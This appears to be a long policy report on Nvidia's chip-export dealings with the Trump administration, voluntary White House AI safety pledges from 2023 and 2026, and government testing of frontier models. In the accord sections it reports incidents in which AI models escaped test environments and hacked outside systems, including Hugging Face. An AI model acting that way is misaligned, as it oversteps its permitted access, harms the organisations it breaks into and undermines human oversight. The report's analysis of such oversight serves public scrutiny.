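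The Commerce Department then had to issue licences to carry out the announcement. In January it began reviewing H200 applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The department required an adequate supply for American buyers, security checks on customers and independent testing, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026). In February Nvidia received permission to ship limited quantities to named customers.

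China again bought very little. Chinese government restrictions kept Nvidia from selling as many H200s as its licences allowed, and the ones it shipped made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending 26 July 2026. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $1 billion. In its forecast for the next quarter, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China.

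### The ballroom and the deleted messages

In October 2025, after the first H20 licences and before the H200 announcement, Nvidia pledged $25 million towards one of Trump's favourite projects, a new White House ballroom. The president was raising private funds for it, and the pledge went through a charity, the Trust for the National Mall. Nvidia asked to remain anonymous, according to documents that a newspaper published a year later. Huang had already told reporters that he was "delighted to help contribute in a small way", as Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is Trump's biggest ally in tech* reported, but he did not name the amount.

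After Huang's closed-door interview in December 2026, Meeks said that, according to Huang, the White House had asked for the donation. The committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast, said Huang had called it an honour. The White House has not explained the circumstances in detail. If Meeks's account is right, anonymity would have hidden the gift from the public and Congress but not from the officials who requested it.

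No public evidence shows that Nvidia received an export licence in exchange for the donation. Nvidia said its support had nothing to do with its business interests, and Huang told senators that the company had given the money for "the United States' ballroom" and not for Trump's. The timing proves little by itself, because Nvidia needed an export decision in almost every month of 2025, so any gift would have come shortly before or after one. For the same reason, giving $25 million to the president's project was almost certain to raise the question of whether the gift and the export decisions were linked.

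According to The New Republic's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops Bombshell About His Ballroom Donation*, Meeks also said Huang had testified that Trump first demanded half the revenue from the H200 sales, and that Huang negotiated this down to 25 per cent. IBTimes UK's *Trump's China Chip Deal With NVIDIA Faces Scrutiny Over $25 Million Donation* notes that nobody has independently confirmed this. The account does resemble Trump's own story about the 15 per cent deal. If true, personal access saved Nvidia a quarter of its revenue on each chip, but the president had also made the original demand.

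Meeks also said that Huang had acknowledged regularly deleting messages, including some he had exchanged with Trump. According to Meeks in IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Admits Deleting Messages With Donald Trump*, an automatic setting had removed some of them, and Huang promised to keep his correspondence in future. Facebook's internal emails were the best evidence of why that company gave way to the Biden White House, and the deleted messages might similarly have shown whether Huang and Trump discussed licences and donations together, separately, or hardly at all.

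### How Huang got his job back

Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 after press reports about his private life, including a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The US government is investigating whether it smuggled chips to China, which the company denies. US officials reportedly suspected the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence. Nobody has publicly established this, and Huang said he did not believe it.

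Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, saying it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government". Trump told CNBC that day that his administration had given the board "assurances, at least with everything we know". The following Sunday he said that "nobody has assurances" that Nvidia had not broken the law.

Accounts of the private contact differ. Huang told senators that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of office, and had said in the first call that he would be delighted if Huang came back. According to Republic World's *Jensen Huang Denies Trump Helped His Return as Nvidia CEO*, Huang also said that Vice President JD Vance had called him and offered the board access to the administration and assurances that his return would not threaten national security. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the China committee, said Huang had earlier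 testified to the House that Vance phoned the board himself to press for the reinstatement. Vance may have called both Huang and the board.

Trump has acknowledged that a falling stock market helped prompt his support. He also had a personal interest, since he owned between $13 million and $62 million of Nvidia stock at the end of August, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in Truthout's *Huang Claims He Wasn't Aware Trump Had Tens of Millions Invested*. The White House says Trump does not manage his own investments, and Huang testified that Trump had never mentioned them to him.

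The board's decision is the clearest case of influence in Nvidia's dealings with Trump, although here officials influenced the company. The board changed its decision within days of the contact and cited the government's input when announcing it. Directors worried about export violations had good reason to want the government's assurance, since it could prosecute the company or refuse it licences. But a president's assurance does not bind prosecutors as a formal settlement would, and the Justice Department had already sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible smuggling. A person familiar with the matter told NPR that the department did not regard the company as a target.

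### Three days of testimony

In June 2026 Huang had declined an invitation to testify to the Senate Banking Committee about AI, according to the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026). Refusing again after his reinstatement would have been much harder to defend. He spent nearly twelve hours in a closed interview with members of two House committees on 1 December and appeared publicly before the Senate committee two days later.

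The House members left frustrated. Mast said the phrases they had heard most often were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". On 2 December they questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. According to lawmakers, Teter said he was not in charge of export compliance, although Huang, the chief executive, had apparently described him as responsible for it. Mast concluded that the company probably had the controls of a video game chipmaker, as reported in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

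At the Senate hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them and had found no proof against Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in the summer of 2025 after the customer obstructed some inspections and, Huang said, seemed unwilling to let Nvidia check every box, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*.

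Trump defended Huang on social media during the hearing, writing that Congress should do its work but let Huang get back to running Nvidia if it found nothing. Trump added that he did not want to preside over a financial collapse (Los Angeles Times, *'I need to be more careful'*). Republican senators seemed unmoved. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska told Huang he did not believe a word he said, and the committee's chair, Tim Scott, was willing to subpoena Nvidia's board (ETV Bharat, *Jensen Huang Faces Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling*, 2026). Jim Banks of Indiana said afterwards that there was a "good chance" Huang had lied (Parks, *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate*, 2026). Banks pointed to inconsistencies in the testimony, but these fall well short of proof.

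The inquiry had also reached the officials who decide on licences. Lawmakers accused Commerce Secretary Lutnick of ignoring warnings about Megaspeed from elsewhere in the government, and Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly criticised Lutnick's department for failing to blacklist the company. After Lutnick withdrew from a public hearing scheduled for 10 December and Scott threatened to compel him, the Commerce Department announced that he would give a sworn, closed-door interview on 17 December, with a transcript to follow, according to The Straits Times' *US Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify to Congress in Nvidia scandal*. But Lutnick seemed to offer a public session on that date, in a post quoted in Head Topics' *Lutnick agrees to testify to Congress on Dec 17*. The White House denied a report that it had told him not to appear.

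House Democrats are separately examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run, affected his decisions on chips. They have not established any wrongdoing, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Aide Lutnick Skips Public Hearing, Agrees To Testify Under Oath*.

### What the access was worth

Public statements and testimony confirm that Huang and Trump met often. The harder questions are whether the meetings changed anything and for how long.

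| Decision | Contact beforehand | Other plausible causes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: White House reportedly pauses limits on the H20 | Dinner on 4 April | Staff losses at BIS | Licence requirement by 9 April |
| July 2025: government promises H20 licences | Meeting on 10 July | Trade talks over rare-earth magnets | About $60 million in licensed sales |
| December 2025: Trump approves the H200 | Meeting on 3 December | Huawei's progress, relations with Xi | Under 1 per cent of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026 |
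| November 2026: board reinstates Huang | Trump's and Vance's calls | Fear of a further fall in the share price | In office in early December, with Congress investigating |

Huang's access probably contributed to both licensing decisions. In each case Trump set aside a security policy that many officials and members of Congress supported, within days of hearing from Huang, who most wanted him to do so. Huang's argument also suited Trump, who liked deals, wanted revenue and cared about the stock market. A chief executive with the same access would have had a much harder time persuading Trump to give up sales and annoy investors.

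Still, AMD got the same terms as Nvidia in August 2025, and in December Trump said that other American chipmakers would get similar ones. Either Huang won a concession for his competitors as well, or Trump had reasons that had little to do with Huang. The most likely such reason is Trump's dealings with China, because both decisions gave him something to offer Xi.

The government did not withdraw the H20 or H200 licences, but other people took away most of their value. Trump's advisers opposed the export of Blackwell, the chip that Chinese companies would have wanted most. The Commerce Department limited how many H200s Nvidia could ship and to whom. Chinese chipmakers had used the months of uncertainty to compete for Nvidia's customers. Above all, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chips, and Huang could not get Trump to fix that. Huang went to Beijing in 2025 and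 later travelled to China with the president's delegation, but neither trip had much visible effect on sales.

Huang's access to Trump clearly helped him at first, by getting him his job back. It then helped to make the investigation worse. Senators might have questioned any chip company about smuggling, but the donation, the deleted messages and the calls from Trump and Vance gave them reason to ask whether the government had deliberately ignored it. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, told Huang that his "cozy, backscratching relation" with the president had compromised national security. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 9 per cent between Huang's reinstatement and the hearing, though investors may have been reacting more to the smuggling inquiry than to his friendship with Trump.

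The exposure also changed Nvidia's conduct in ways the private meetings had not. Around the time of the hearings, the company announced that it would appoint a chief compliance officer and require cloud companies outside the United States to run software that helps verify where its chips are. According to Huang, Nvidia had known about the federal investigation of Megaspeed since 2024.

Congress may now limit the discretion over chip exports that made Trump worth lobbying. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, and the AI Overwatch Act would let congressional committees review some sales and try to block them. Both bills have bipartisan support, and lawmakers hoped to act before the end of 2026. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, a licence from the president will no longer be enough, and Huang will also have to persuade some of the people who questioned him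 in December.

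## Safety pledges AI companies signed at the White House

No federal law requires a company to test an AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Two presidents have instead asked companies for voluntary commitments, which are public promises to the government that carry no legal penalty of their own if broken. Joe Biden obtained safety commitments from sixteen companies between July 2023 and July 2024, and Donald Trump signed an accord with six in September 2026.

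Officials may write a pledge and negotiate the wording, or an executive may write one and offer it to the president. Either way, any company whose signature matters can hold out for softer wording, which is probably why these pledges use words like "robust" and "appropriate" so often.

Officials get a result within weeks, without a vote in Congress or a fight in court. Companies get the president's public approval, some influence over the standards, and perhaps a delay in regulation. Signing demands little of a company and earns it goodwill (*g* in the compliance condition), so it may sensibly sign a pledge that it would not find worth keeping. Keeping the pledge is a separate decision with its own burdens, which a company is more likely to accept if somebody checks.

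### The 2023 commitments

The first seven companies to sign, in July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, when the White House also publicised new federal guidelines on how developers could prevent misuse of their models.

The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company some way behind OpenAI could have released its best model yet without the commitments applying to it. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI when he returned to office,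 but he left the commitments alone.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether the companies kept their pledges. The table shows the eight commitments and its average score for the sixteen companies on each.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Have staff and outside experts try to make models misbehave ("red-teaming"), looking at biological, chemical, cyber and other risks | 35% |
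| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Protect the files that contain a trained model | 17% or 23% |
| Outside reports of flaws | Reward people who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| Marking AI content | Help people recognise audio and images made by AI | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for | 64% |
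| Research on social risks | Support safety staff and research, privacy and the protection of children | 55% |
| Benefits to society | Apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about it | 35% |

### How well the companies kept them

The commitments included no test for whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and awarded a point for each question when they found enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

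The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple came last with four points (13 per cent), though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Even the 53 per cent average is somewhat generous. Fourteen companies received full points for marking AI content, but half of the signatories got those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. Without that commitment, the average falls to about 47 per cent. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder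 to detect.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. By one count, eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Wang and colleagues give two averages, 17 and 23 per cent, because they scored Palantir at zero in one place and at 100 per cent in another. Either average would be the lowest among the eight commitments.

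Some of the promises were easy to keep. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. All sixteen also got a point for belonging to an AI safety forum, because they had joined a consortium run by a government institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. They had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, test their models. They were also the only two whose testing covered every risk on the White House's list.

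A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise, because the companies had not agreed to publish what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting. Some companies have a good reason not to disclose details of their security, since a detailed account of how they guard model weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that, for each security question, at least one company had published something useful. The commitment on weights also made little sense for some signatories, which mostly used other companies' models.

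The opposite error is also possible. The researchers relied on the companies' own documents, so a company could earn a point for describing a security practice well even if it followed the practice badly, and an outside researcher has no way to catch this.

Asking the companies directly does not solve the problem. On the first anniversary of the pledge, MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on testing and on marking AI content, but less on sharing information, enabling outsiders to report flaws, and reporting publicly. Wang and colleagues' own results were broadly similar, although scores for testing were low once they included the companies that signed later.

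Neither study shows how much the White House changed what companies did, because neither scored the companies before they signed. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the pledge, and it would surely have tested its next model without the pledge too. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business practices better. If so, those companies were already doing some of what they pledged.

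Two changes are easier to credit to the pledge. First, days after signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for sharing safety practices. They had just promised to establish or join such a forum, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. By the time the companies were scored, Amazon and Meta had joined, and the forum's six members received the six highest scores. Second, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to give a government institute access to their models, which no law required. Their promise to share information made this a natural next step, but the institute did not exist when they signed, and the companies also wanted a good relationship with it.

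Wang and colleagues blamed much of the uncertainty on the White House, which had not set up a way to monitor the commitments or tell the public about them. They recommended that future pledges define success, give different duties to different kinds of company, and require signatories to publish evidence. They suggested a report six months after signing. Anthropic had already put up a web page that matched its various commitments to its actions, and any other signatory could easily do the same.

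### How Zuckerberg's draft became the 2026 accord

The next White House pledge followed a series of disclosures by AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the systems they were supposed to stay in. By September some chief executives were calling for a slowdown.

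The administration had been considering something stricter than a pledge. One proposal was a national body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers have to join and that can fine or expel them. The AI version would have tested advanced models for security risks before their release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and some senior officials supported it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suggested a looser, voluntary association like the one film studios use to run their own ratings.

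In mid-August, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump and opposed the independent body, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which summarised a Politico report. Zuckerberg reportedly also said that anyone appointed to oversee AI should share Trump's enthusiasm for innovation. A White House spokesman said all the options were still under discussion.

On 24 September, at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that their conversation led to the accord. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang gathered support for it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's sources as saying that Huang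 and administration officials also helped shape the text.

Five days after the dinner, Trump, Johnson and the executives agreed on the text over lunch at the White House. It was about 300 words long, according to *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, an article on the Vietnamese news site 24h.

The evidence that Zuckerberg shaped the text is fairly good, even though the sources are anonymous. Two news organisations spoke to several people and got similar accounts, and Zuckerberg presented the principles to reporters after the lunch. The evidence that he stopped a stronger regulator is much weaker. Trump had long opposed new AI rules, Sacks and Elon Musk also preferred a voluntary scheme, and officials had not formally dropped the idea of an independent body. But the accord lets each company choose its own auditor, which is much closer to what Zuckerberg wanted than to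 what Hassabis supported.

An executive who writes his own company's duties knows better than an official what engineers can realistically do, and competitors may be more willing to listen to him. But he has no reason to include a duty that would burden his company. A White House aide who wanted a tougher text would have had to push for changes in the few days before a presidential event where everyone expected an agreement.

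### What the signatories promised

The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg and Huang. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, although both companies develop AI models and had joined the 2023 commitments.

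The White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities covers companies that train and deploy frontier models and has four layers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording, which the table summarises.

| Layer | What each company promised | What the text leaves open |
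|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | How dangerous a model must be before the company stops training it or holds back its release |
| Internal team | Empower staff to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team can overrule the managers responsible for a product |
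| External audit | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are operating as intended | Who qualifies, what they may see, how often they come and whether anyone publishes their findings |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee of directors oversee the controls and receive reports from the teams and auditors | Which directors count as independent, and what they must do after a bad report |

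Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

The four layers closely resemble how large American companies check their accounts. Managers run financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside accounting firm examines the results, and a committee of directors oversees the process. This works reasonably well in finance because accounting rules define correct accounts. AI companies have no agreed standard for a safe model, and the accord does not set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

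Much of the external audit's value therefore depends on the phrase "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose it designs a filter to block 80 per cent of requests for help with a chemical weapon, and the filter does so. An auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended, even though one in five of these requests gets through. To judge whether 80 per cent is enough, the auditor would need a standard from outside the company.

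The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also a problem, because it seems to let a company use either one, and the two may do quite different jobs. An auditor typically checks whether a company follows its own procedures. An evaluator tests the model itself, for example by seeing whether it can break into a computer network. A company could pass one check and fail the other if, say, it followed its procedures but its model was dangerous.

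The promise about hacking is the strictest part of the text because it commits companies to a result. A company breaks it if one of its models hacks into a stranger's computer, even if the company monitored its models diligently. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents of roughly this kind, so they were promising to do better than they had that summer. But the accord sets out no consequence for a company if its model hacks into someone's computer again.

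### What the companies were already doing

Five of the six signatories had also signed the 2023 commitments. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues had given all five a point for testing their models internally and another for having outsiders test them. They did not score the sixth, xAI. In September 2024, OpenAI had also made its safety committee an independent board committee with the power to delay a release. The first and fourth layers largely describe arrangements OpenAI already had on paper.

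Events at OpenAI show how little those arrangements guarantee. In July 2026 the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. Months earlier, the company had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models, according to a New York Times report cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In company emails, executives reportedly called for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. OpenAI evidently had people who could see the danger, so a team like the one in the accord's second layer would have helped only if it could have stopped the tests.

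For most signatories, the biggest change is probably the outside check on whether their controls work. Outside testing was common before the accord, but it usually covered one model shortly before its release. An auditor who also examined training, security and complaint handling could have found the problem at OpenAI before anyone was hacked. Whether auditors can examine these areas depends on their contracts with the companies.

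The accord may matter most for xAI, which had made fewer public promises than OpenAI or Anthropic and so probably has more to build. It is also the company where outsiders have the least information to judge whether anything has changed.

### From signatures to deadlines

The accord contained no timetable. On the day of the signing, Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety and said he would soon choose a new AI adviser. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton in charge of it. The task force started work with a 120-day deadline, which falls in early February 2027.

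The task force has also taken up incident reporting, which the accord does not mention. Under the accord, a company has to fix a problem it finds, but it does not have to tell the government, its competitors or the people affected. Several incidents in 2026 became public only because the companies or their victims disclosed them. A shared reporting system would help other developers look for the same fault, though companies may report less if they expect officials to use the reports against them.

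Clayton has said that he told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected. If Anthropic complied, his request secured help that no pledge required and that a lawsuit would have taken years to obtain. But this is Clayton's own account, and Anthropic had its own reasons to help. Duball reported that the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public warned investors it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", so it would want to be on good terms with those organisations.

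The companies got their first deadlines on 3 December, when members of the task force met representatives of all six. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended on its behalf. According to a White House statement reported by CNA, the companies agreed to do the following:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
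- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

So far these are promises rather than changes in conduct, but they improve on those made in 2023. An outsider can check whether a company has named an auditor by a given day, and officials can follow one progress meeting with another. The first set is also easy to meet, because a company could do so by choosing some employees, signing a contract and publishing a plan, without changing how it trains or tests any model.

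The companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards they will be audited against. An auditor hired before the standards are written may help the company improve them, but it will then be judging its own advice, which makes a critical report less likely.

Officials and companies also used the statement to repeat the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the methods that keep data secret. This had little to do with the accord. The view may well be correct, but the joint statement shows that the government can use regular safety meetings to settle what companies will say publicly about a danger. If their own researchers later reached a more worrying conclusion, the companies would have to contradict a statement they had made with the White House.

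### An audit as a promise and as a legal duty

Illinois's SB 315 also provides for an independent audit, but makes it a legal duty. A company that promises the same audit voluntarily under the accord does not take on a legal duty by doing so.

The accord covers only the companies that chose to sign, so Microsoft, Amazon and any new developer that becomes important next year have no duties under it. A statute applies to every company that fits its definition, whether or not the company has had informal contact with officials. A state has to write that definition carefully, because a test based on model size or company revenue may miss a small developer with a dangerous product.

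The accord may take effect sooner than a law would. The companies agreed to have auditors by the end of 2026, three months after signing, whereas lawmakers usually give companies time to prepare before a new duty takes effect. But the companies have promised only to hire an auditor, and have set no date for finishing the first audit or for a second one.

Independence is harder to secure than either of these. The accord uses the word without defining it, and each company will choose and pay its own auditor. American accounting had the same problem at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million for other services. In 2002, Congress banned accounting firms from selling many other services to listed companies they audit, and required a committee of directors, instead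 of managers, to hire the auditor. An AI evaluator that also sells consulting to a developer, or hopes to test its next model, has a similar reason to be lenient. No signatory has promised to avoid such arrangements.

The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it, as a statute can, but other laws make the promise slightly more enforceable than its text suggests. The FTC can treat a false public promise as a deceptive practice. In 2011, the agency accused Google of breaking its own privacy promises when launching its social network Buzz, and Google had to accept twenty years of outside privacy audits. A listed company that falsely told investors it had an independent auditor could also be violating securities law.

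Such a case would be easiest to prove over specific, checkable promises. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the FTC could quickly prove the claim untrue, but it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". The FTC would also have to be willing to bring the case. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that is helping the companies carry out the accord. Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

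The legal duty should also last longer. A company can quietly stop following a pledge when officials lose interest, but a state law stays in force until the legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. Members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws. If they succeeded without writing a federal audit requirement, the companies that signed the accord would be left with only its audit commitment.

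### The case for letting companies police themselves

Trump defended the accord mainly by arguing that AI models are so complex that outsiders would find it "very hard" to get into them, and that companies have enough at stake to behave well. He called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Johnson also defended the accord, telling reporters that the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI were already obsolete and that lawmakers had not reached a consensus on what should replace them.

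Johnson's argument is the strongest of these. It resembles Tim Wu's case against writing detailed rules for a new industry. A statute written in 2024 might have focused on chatbots that gave harmful answers and barely covered agents that break into computers. But a law can require an audit and leave the details of the tests to an agency that updates them. The requirement to audit company accounts has lasted through enormous changes in what companies do.

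Trump's argument that models are too complex for government experts to examine partly undermines the accord he was defending. Such models are probably also too complex for an outside auditor who depends on the company for access. If an auditor can examine them, a government inspector could too, provided the government paid enough to hire one. CAISI already tests models when developers agree to it.

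The companies have a lot at stake. OpenAI faces a class action lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, and a serious accident could frighten customers and investors. But these incentives existed before the incidents of 2026 and did not prevent them. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would also fall on people who have no contract with its developer. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that a race between developers drives unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". He wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

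Companies would also struggle to police one another under this accord. They will meet to discuss standards, but none has the right to read a competitor's audit or inspect its controls. A company that discovered a rival's failure might report it, since the rival would lose customers. Or it might keep quiet, because a scandal at one developer could bring regulation for all of them.

Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force has no durable strategy authorised by Congress, and the same objection applies to the accord. Trump can change the task force's priorities or replace its chair at any time, and his successor will have no duty to continue it. The Secure by Design pledge similarly lost momentum when the officials who ran it left.

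The signatories conceded part of this in the accord, accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Stan quotes Zuckerberg telling reporters that "this is a start". Neither the accord nor Zuckerberg's remark included a condition for when a law would be needed. If the companies meet their first deadlines, they can argue that a law is unnecessary. If they miss them, officials will have to decide whether to embarrass six of the country's most valuable companies over a promise that the president also signed.

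## Government requests about the release of particular AI models

The 2026 accord does not specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer holds it back. Earlier that year, officials had tried to settle that question for individual models. In April they objected to Anthropic's plans for Claude Mythos Preview. In June they forced the company to withdraw Claude Fable 5, and two weeks later they asked OpenAI to limit the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies had agreed to let the government test their models, but those agreements gave officials no obvious way to stop a release.

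### What the testing agreements allow

OpenAI and Anthropic began giving the government access to their models in 2024, under agreements with the institute that is now CAISI. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers, not including Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

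The developers give CAISI a model before its public release, and CAISI can continue to study it afterward. They often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. A model that refuses to plan an attack on a bank's network may still be able to carry one out. Evaluators also need the ordinary version to test how well the safeguards work. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

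CAISI says the agreements keep the government informed and encourage "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement mentions no power to delay a release, so a developer that disliked a finding could apparently launch its model anyway. Outsiders would struggle to find out if this happened. According to Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare*, officials did not say which models they had tested or what they had changed in the renegotiated agreements, although OpenAI confirmed that it had handed over GPT-5.5 before launch.

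CAISI's position is also insecure. Congress has not given it a permanent legal basis, and one of its directors, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and had given up Anthropic shares to join the government. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. If the White House can remove a director over his links to one developer, people have more reason to doubt CAISI's findings about that developer, favourable or not.

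### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies and institutions, warning that its abilities made wider distribution too risky. The restricted-access programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to help defenders repair their systems.

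About a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. The Star's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) lists the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's parent company, Microsoft and two security companies as participants, and heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* adds Elon Musk. No published account says that Vance or Bessent asked Anthropic to restrict the model. Anthropic had its own reasons to restrict it, so the limited launch is poor evidence of official influence.

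On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). OODA Loop reports that the chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)). The officials hardly needed to threaten the banks, because banks already want to fix flaws in their software before thieves find them.

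On 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Bessent at the White House. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that complaints about the dispute had reached Wiles and that she wanted to hear Amodei out. Both sides called the meeting productive in statements quoted in Arab News' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together amid rising fear*.

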